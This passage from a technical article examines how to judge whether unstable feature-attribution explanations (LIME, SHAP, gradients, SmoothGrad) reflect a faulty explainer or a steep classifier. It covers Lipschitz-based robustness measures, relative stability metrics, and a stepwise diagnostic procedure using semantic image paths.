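where e(x) is the explanation. L(x) is a local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input among all neighbours within a distance ε. They keep the measure local because nobody expects two very different inputs to have similar explanations.

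They set ε to 0.1 and used an optimiser to search for the worst neighbour, with a limit of 200 explanations per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. For categorical data, where a slight change makes no sense, they compared each input only with real test examples within the same distance.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested explainers on random forests trained on standard tabular datasets, a logistic regression for COMPAS, a network for handwritten digits and a ResNet for photographs. In the ResNet test, they searched for a small change to the input that would alter the explanation, and found a version of a bull mastiff photograph that people can hardly tell from the original. The network's confidence was 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, but the gradient heatmaps were remarkably different. They conclude that most explainers aren't robust, and that those that work by altering the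 input, such as LIME, are more prone to instability than those based on gradients.

They describe the intended changes as too small to alter the prediction much, but the formula doesn't require this. Agarwal and colleagues, however, include the condition that both inputs get the same predicted class, and DFKI's online catalogue of metrics also lists the test among those that preserve the prediction.

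The missing condition matters for the random forests. A forest averages the votes of many decision trees, and each tree switches its vote abruptly when a feature crosses a cut-off. Suppose two inputs with four features lie 0.0001 apart, and one tree in a hundred votes differently on them. The output then changes by 0.01. Exact Shapley values add up to the output, so they must change by at least 0.01 in total, which is a straight-line distance of at least 0.005. That is at least 50 times the distance between the inputs, so an explainer that got every score right would look very unstable.

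Sampling noise also inflates the ratio. If two runs of LIME on the same input differ by 0.01, a neighbour at a distance of 0.001 gives a ratio of about 10 even if the classifier treats both inputs identically. The optimiser searches for the largest ratio, so it will tend to find such neighbours. Part of LIME's poor result may therefore be due to noise.

### One number, two causes

For the two constructed classifiers, we can work out L exactly. The table gives its value at t = 0.59, with ε = 0.1.

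| Attribution | Max classifier | Threshold classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 200 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1.14 | 100 |

The worst neighbour for the max classifier's gradient lies just past (0.595, 0.595), where the frame value exceeds the brow value. The classifier's output hardly changes there, so the 200 comes from what the gradient measures. The 100 comes from the jump in the threshold classifier's output at 0.6. A reader couldn't identify this difference from the two numbers alone.

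In an example in the 2018 paper, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier and much less stable ones for a small neural network, with the same two features in both cases. This comparison can't show whether the classifier or the explainers caused the difference. Both explainers fit linear models, so they are least likely to go wrong on a linear classifier, and switching to the neural network made their task harder as well as changing the classifier.

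Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the question of fault by imagining an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, with different noise mattering in different images. They think there is probably no absolute answer to whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels. Someone debugging the classifier needs an exact account, including the noise, but someone who wants to understand both the classifier and what it models needs the aspects that the classifier uses consistently. In the second case, the explanation may have to be more stable than the classifier itself.

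This division is reasonable, but readers should know that the steadier explanation describes the classifier's consistent behavior and leaves out part of what produced this particular output.

### The case for blaming the classifier

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) uses the term "blame problem" for uncertainty about whether the explanation or the classifier caused a bad test result. One of its examples is an input close to the border between two classes. Slight noise moves some copies of the input across the border, where the classifier's output changes sharply and the explanation may change with it. The tester then calls the explainer unstable, although the classifier caused the change.

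*ExSum* (2022) makes a similar argument with a decision tree that first tests whether a feature is above or below a cut-off near 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree is likely to use entirely different features. A correct explainer should report this difference, and *ExSum* concludes that robustness "generally conflicts with correctness". Potyka and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in their theory of faithfulness.

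The tree is a harder case than the border between classes because it could give two nearly identical applicants the same confidence, using income for one and age for the other. A tester who checks only the output would see no reason to blame the classifier.

A classifier has to change its answer somewhere between a bare face and a face with glasses. A steep change in its confidence there can cause a failed continuity test, but it isn't necessarily a defect in the classifier. That depends on how gradually its confidence should change, which the test can't determine.

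The argument also can't excuse every failure. In the bull mastiff example, the two confidences differed by only 0.0001, so the output didn't change abruptly. One can still defend the gradient as a correct measure of sensitivity, but that defence doesn't extend to LIME or any other explainer that fails under the same conditions.

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) links the probability that an explainer gives similar explanations for similar inputs to the probability that the classifier is locally smooth. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that these guarantees cover SHAP, RISE and an explainer that leaves out one feature at a time. If one of these explainers is very unstable where the classifier's output has been shown to be smooth, the classifier is probably not at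 fault, and sampling noise is the first thing to check.

A classifier with smooth output can still have gradient explanations that change abruptly, as the max classifier shows. Averaging over noisy inputs limits how fast the explanations can change. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a Lipschitz bound for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, a variant of LIME. The bound grows with the size of the classifier's gradients and shrinks as the noise gets wider, so the same explainer can still be steadier for one classifier than for another.

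### Borrowing a classifier whose reasons we know

Akhavan Rahnama's way out is to test explainers on classifiers simple enough to supply the right answer. In a logistic regression, the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the features,

log odds = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + …,

so each product w·x is that feature's contribution. If an explainer's scores differ from these products, the fault lies with the explainer.

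The same idea supplies an agreed limit on acceptable change, which Akhavan Rahnama finds missing from robustness tests. When the input changes, each feature's contribution changes by its weight times the change in that feature. The ratio in the 2018 test therefore can't exceed the largest absolute weight. If the weights are 2 and −1, for instance, the explanations from any explainer of the log odds with L above 2 are changing too fast. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could have used this limit for COMPAS, where their classifier was a logistic regression, but they show only the pair of explanations with the largest ratio.

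This method has two limits. An explainer that does well on a logistic regression may do badly on a deep network, as Akhavan Rahnama concedes. The tester also has to choose what counts as the right answer. Earlier benchmarks used the model's weights, which Akhavan Rahnama rejects because they are the same for every input. But an explainer that computes the gradient of the log odds should return those weights.

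### Explanations as evidence about the world

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, starts from what people want an explanation for. If they want to know only how one model produced its output, an unstable explanation may be fine. But often they are using the model only to learn about patterns in the world.

For that purpose, Hancox-Li gives reasons to distrust an explanation that changes when the input changes slightly. Measurements have limited precision, so an error too small to affect the prediction could determine which explanation a person gets. We also expect a model to process neighbouring inputs in similar ways, especially if they lead to the same output. And similar events in the world usually have similar explanations, except in a few chaotic systems.

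The expectation about the model is the weakest of these. The decision tree in *ExSum* violates exactly this expectation, so anyone who relies on it has assumed that the classifier is not at fault.

Hancox-Li's main idea of robustness is that several partly independent methods lead to the same explanation, which is broader than steadiness under small changes. The argument comes from the philosophy of science. If three independent methods each go wrong one time in five, all three go wrong together less than one time in a hundred. But explainers are rarely so independent. LIME and KernelSHAP work in such similar ways that an artefact of the altered inputs could cause errors in both.

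Robustness in this sense can fail even when every explanation is correct. Many models can predict equally well for different reasons, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Hancox-Li cites a study of equally accurate models for the COMPAS data, in which criminal history mattered less in the models where race mattered more. An accurate explanation of any one of these models would be a poor guide to the data.

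A correct explanation of the model in use could also mislead the person affected by the decision. An organisation could pick whichever model has the most acceptable explanation, such as one in which race seems unimportant, and then truthfully report how that model works. Hancox-Li therefore thinks that a refused borrower may need to know about the alternative models, because people tend to take an explanation as a justification. A data scientist who knows how models are developed may need only the explanation of the one in use.

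Hancox-Li also disagrees with the 2018 remark about debugging. An unstable explanation can help a developer check that a model's calculations behave as expected. But it is a poor guide to improving the model, because the developer needs to know which features or additional data would capture something real.

These arguments show why a true but unstable explanation can be unhelpful, but not that the explainer should make it steadier. If equally good models disagree, the remedy is to compare them, and Hancox-Li recommends summarizing how a feature's importance varies among them. Averaging one erratic model's explanations only gives a neater account of that model. A borrower rejected by a bank for an erratic reason also has a particular interest in knowing that the reason was erratic.

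Agreement between models doesn't prove that their reason is sound either. If the huskies in the training photographs stand in snow and the wolves don't, every accurate model may rely on snow. The explanations would then be robust in Hancox-Li's sense, and the pattern would be real in the photographs, but it would be useless for recognising a husky indoors.

### Robustness as a sign of faithfulness

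Both sides so far treat robustness and correctness as desirable but separate. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) connect the two in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, which is mostly about language models. They argue that an interpretation that satisfies robustness "should help uncover causally faithful explanations".

Their example is a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose one unit in the network determines the masculine article, and that in the training data all doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The unit could stand for "doctor", in which case the system assigns gender by profession, or for "male", in which case the unit only expresses the gender of the person in the sentence. Every training sentence fits both readings, so only sentences unlike the training data can decide between them, such as one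 about a man who isn't a doctor.

To make the test precise, Lee and colleagues want the difference in the unit's activation between two examples to be proportional to their difference in meaning. This requirement resembles semantic continuity, but it avoids much of the difficulty of assigning fault because it tests a hypothesis about what the unit does. If the activation doesn't follow the profession, the tester rejects the hypothesis and has no reason to blame the network or the explainer.

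The argument works for a claim that could have failed, but not for steadiness in general, because an explanation that is the same for every input is also steady. Lee and colleagues grant that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient, and they offer no experiment of their own to show how often robust explanations are faithful.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines a different kind of stability, more closely tied to the classifier. The tester keeps only the features the explanation selects, adds at most r others at random, and records how often the prediction stays the same. In one example, LIME and SHAP selected largely overlapping parts of an image but had very different stability rates, so two explanations that look alike to a person can differ in how well they support the prediction.

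However, this kind of stability doesn't single out one correct explanation. Suppose the max classifier predicts "with glasses" whenever its confidence is above 0.5. At t = 0.59, the frame alone gives 0.59, the brow alone gives 0.60, and both together give 0.60, so "the frame" and "the brow" are both perfectly stable explanations of the same prediction.

### Tests that take the classifier into account

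The simplest way to make a continuity test account for the classifier is to compare only inputs with the same predicted class. This correctly exempts the threshold classifier's step from 0 to 1. But confidence can change a great deal within a class. If it rises from 0.55 to 0.95, attributions that sum to the output must change by at least 0.40 in total, even though the label stays the same.

Agarwal and colleagues keep the condition and also change what the test divides by. All their measures start from the relative change in the explanation, which divides each score's change by the original score. *Relative input stability* compares this with the relative change in the input:

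max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖.

*Relative representation stability* replaces the input with the network's internal representation r:

max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(r(x) − r(x′)) / r(x)‖.

*Relative output stability* divides by the change in the logits, as in the formula for the glasses experiment. For all three measures, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

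Suppose a classifier uses only the frame, and its confidence rises from 0.55 at t = 0.59 to 0.95 at t = 0.61. If the frame's score equals the confidence, it rises by 73%. The frame value rises by only 3.4%, so the input measure is about 21. The logit rises by 2.74, so the output measure is about 0.27. A tester who looks only at the input measure would judge the explanation highly unstable, but can see from the output measure that it changed because the classifier did.

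Measuring relative change can let pixels that hardly matter dominate the result, because a score that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one that goes from 0.4 to 0.8. The formula also divides by zero when a score starts at zero, as one does in the max classifier's gradient, (0, 1). That gradient is the sort of explanation the test should catch.

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explainers, including a random control, on data about credit, bail and income. They took 100 test inputs per dataset and altered each one 50 times. No explainer was completely stable. By the representation measures, SmoothGrad was the most stable on average, ahead of the others by 12.7%. Its stability is unsurprising because it averages over nearby inputs, and it doesn't show that SmoothGrad was the most correct.

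They also prove that the input measure is at most the representation measure times a constant that reflects how fast the representation changes with the input. Some of what looks like instability in the explainer can therefore come from the network's early layers. The bound is loose in practice, averaging 233% higher than the measured value.

All of these measures miss the opposite error, an explanation that stays the same when the prediction changes. For example, the threshold classifier's gradient is (0, 0) on both sides of the jump. A tester who discards every pair with different labels will never find this error. Finding it requires a separate test that uses only those pairs and checks for suspiciously similar explanations.

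### What counts as a neighbour, and as a change

Dembinsky and colleagues sorted metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. The tests in one group, "neighborhood continuity", differ in which inputs they compare. According to DFKI's catalogue, some use every input within a fixed distance, some use the nearest real examples, and some use only examples with the same predicted label. Others alter the input in ways that make sense for the subject, or require similar logits.

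These choices can reverse the verdict. For the max classifier at t = 0.5, if the tester changes each feature by at most 0.04, the frame value never overtakes the brow value and the gradient's L is 0. If the limit is 0.1, the frame value can overtake the brow value, and L is 20. Neither limit is wrong, but the larger one is better for somebody who measures the features to within 0.1, because two readings of the same face could then fall on different sides of the switch.

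The choice of distance between explanations matters as well. As an example, Akhavan Rahnama compares two explanations, (0.21, 0.10, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.30, 0.12), of an input whose true scores are (0.32, 0.20, 0.42). Rank correlation favours the first, and so do straight-line distance (0.18 against 0.33) and cosine similarity (0.99 against 0.82). Akhavan Rahnama mistakenly says that the last two favour the second explanation.

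The point is still right, as a different example shows. If the true scores are (0.40, 0.38, 0.10), the explanation (0.38, 0.40, 0.10) is very close in Euclidean distance but puts the top two features in the wrong order. The explanation (0.80, 0.76, 0.20) is much further away, but its rank correlation and cosine similarity with the true scores are both 1.

### An order for finding the fault

Dembinsky and colleagues explain why looking at the heatmap isn't enough. A sensible heatmap can mean that the classifier and the explainer both work or that both failed, and a strange one can mean that one or the other failed. A person who judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion in only one of these four cases. The checks below start with the images and end with continuity, because an early fault can make the later checks meaningless.

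The first step is to show the path to people. In the example of the twenty faces, they would see the images in random order, say how sure they are that each face has glasses, and point out anything else that differs. If they notice a jump at the ninth image, or if the eyebrows darken along with the frame, the path is at fault, and the tester needs new images before drawing any conclusion about the classifier.

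The next step is to plot the classifier's confidence and logit along the path, and to generate more images between the two neighbours wherever the confidence jumps. The extra images show whether the classifier is merely steep or discontinuous at any scale that matters, and whether the heatmap changes at the same place as the confidence. Definition 4 of Huang and colleagues compares the order of these changes, but the plot also shows their size and position.

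The tester can then check whether the explanation is correct, starting with its noise. Running the explainer many times on each of the two images gives a range of scores for every patch. Conti and colleagues measure how well two such ranges separate by

d = 1 − (area under both curves) / (area under either curve),

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They use it to compare two features of one input, but it works equally well for one patch in two images. If both distributions are bell curves of the same width and their averages differ by one standard deviation, d is 0.55. At two standard deviations it is 0.81. A change in the heatmap with a low d could be noise.

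Removing the highlighted patches is the usual test of correctness, but it can mislead. In one of Akhavan Rahnama's examples, a ResNet still recognises a bird after the tester removes the bird's body from the picture, so an explanation that highlighted the body looks wrong. Akhavan Rahnama attributes this to how the network behaves on the altered picture. Alternatively, the network may have had two sufficient reasons, like the max classifier at t = 0.59.

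A neighbouring image on a semantic path provides a better replacement patch than a grey square, because it shows nearly the same face. Suppose the heatmap moves to the eyes at the ninth image, just as the confidence rises from 0.05 to 0.95. The tester can paste the ninth image's eye region into the eighth. If the confidence rises to about 0.95, the change around the eyes was enough to cause the jump. Pasting everything except the eyes should then leave the confidence near 0.05. Repeating the test by pasting from the eighth image into the ninth helps check whether either region would have been enough. If the cheek causes the rise instead, the heatmap is wrong, even if it changes smoothly.

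It makes sense to judge continuity only at this point, and only between images for which the classifier gives nearly the same output and, as far as the exchanges show, for the same reasons. If the heatmap jumps between two such images by more than its noise, the explainer is at fault. If the output stays the same but a different region now produces it, the heatmap should change. If the confidence jumps for the reason the heatmap shows, the explainer is working correctly. Whether the confidence should have jumped there depends on how people rated the faces. If their certainty rose gradually over several images, the classifier needs retraining, and smoothing its heatmap won't help.
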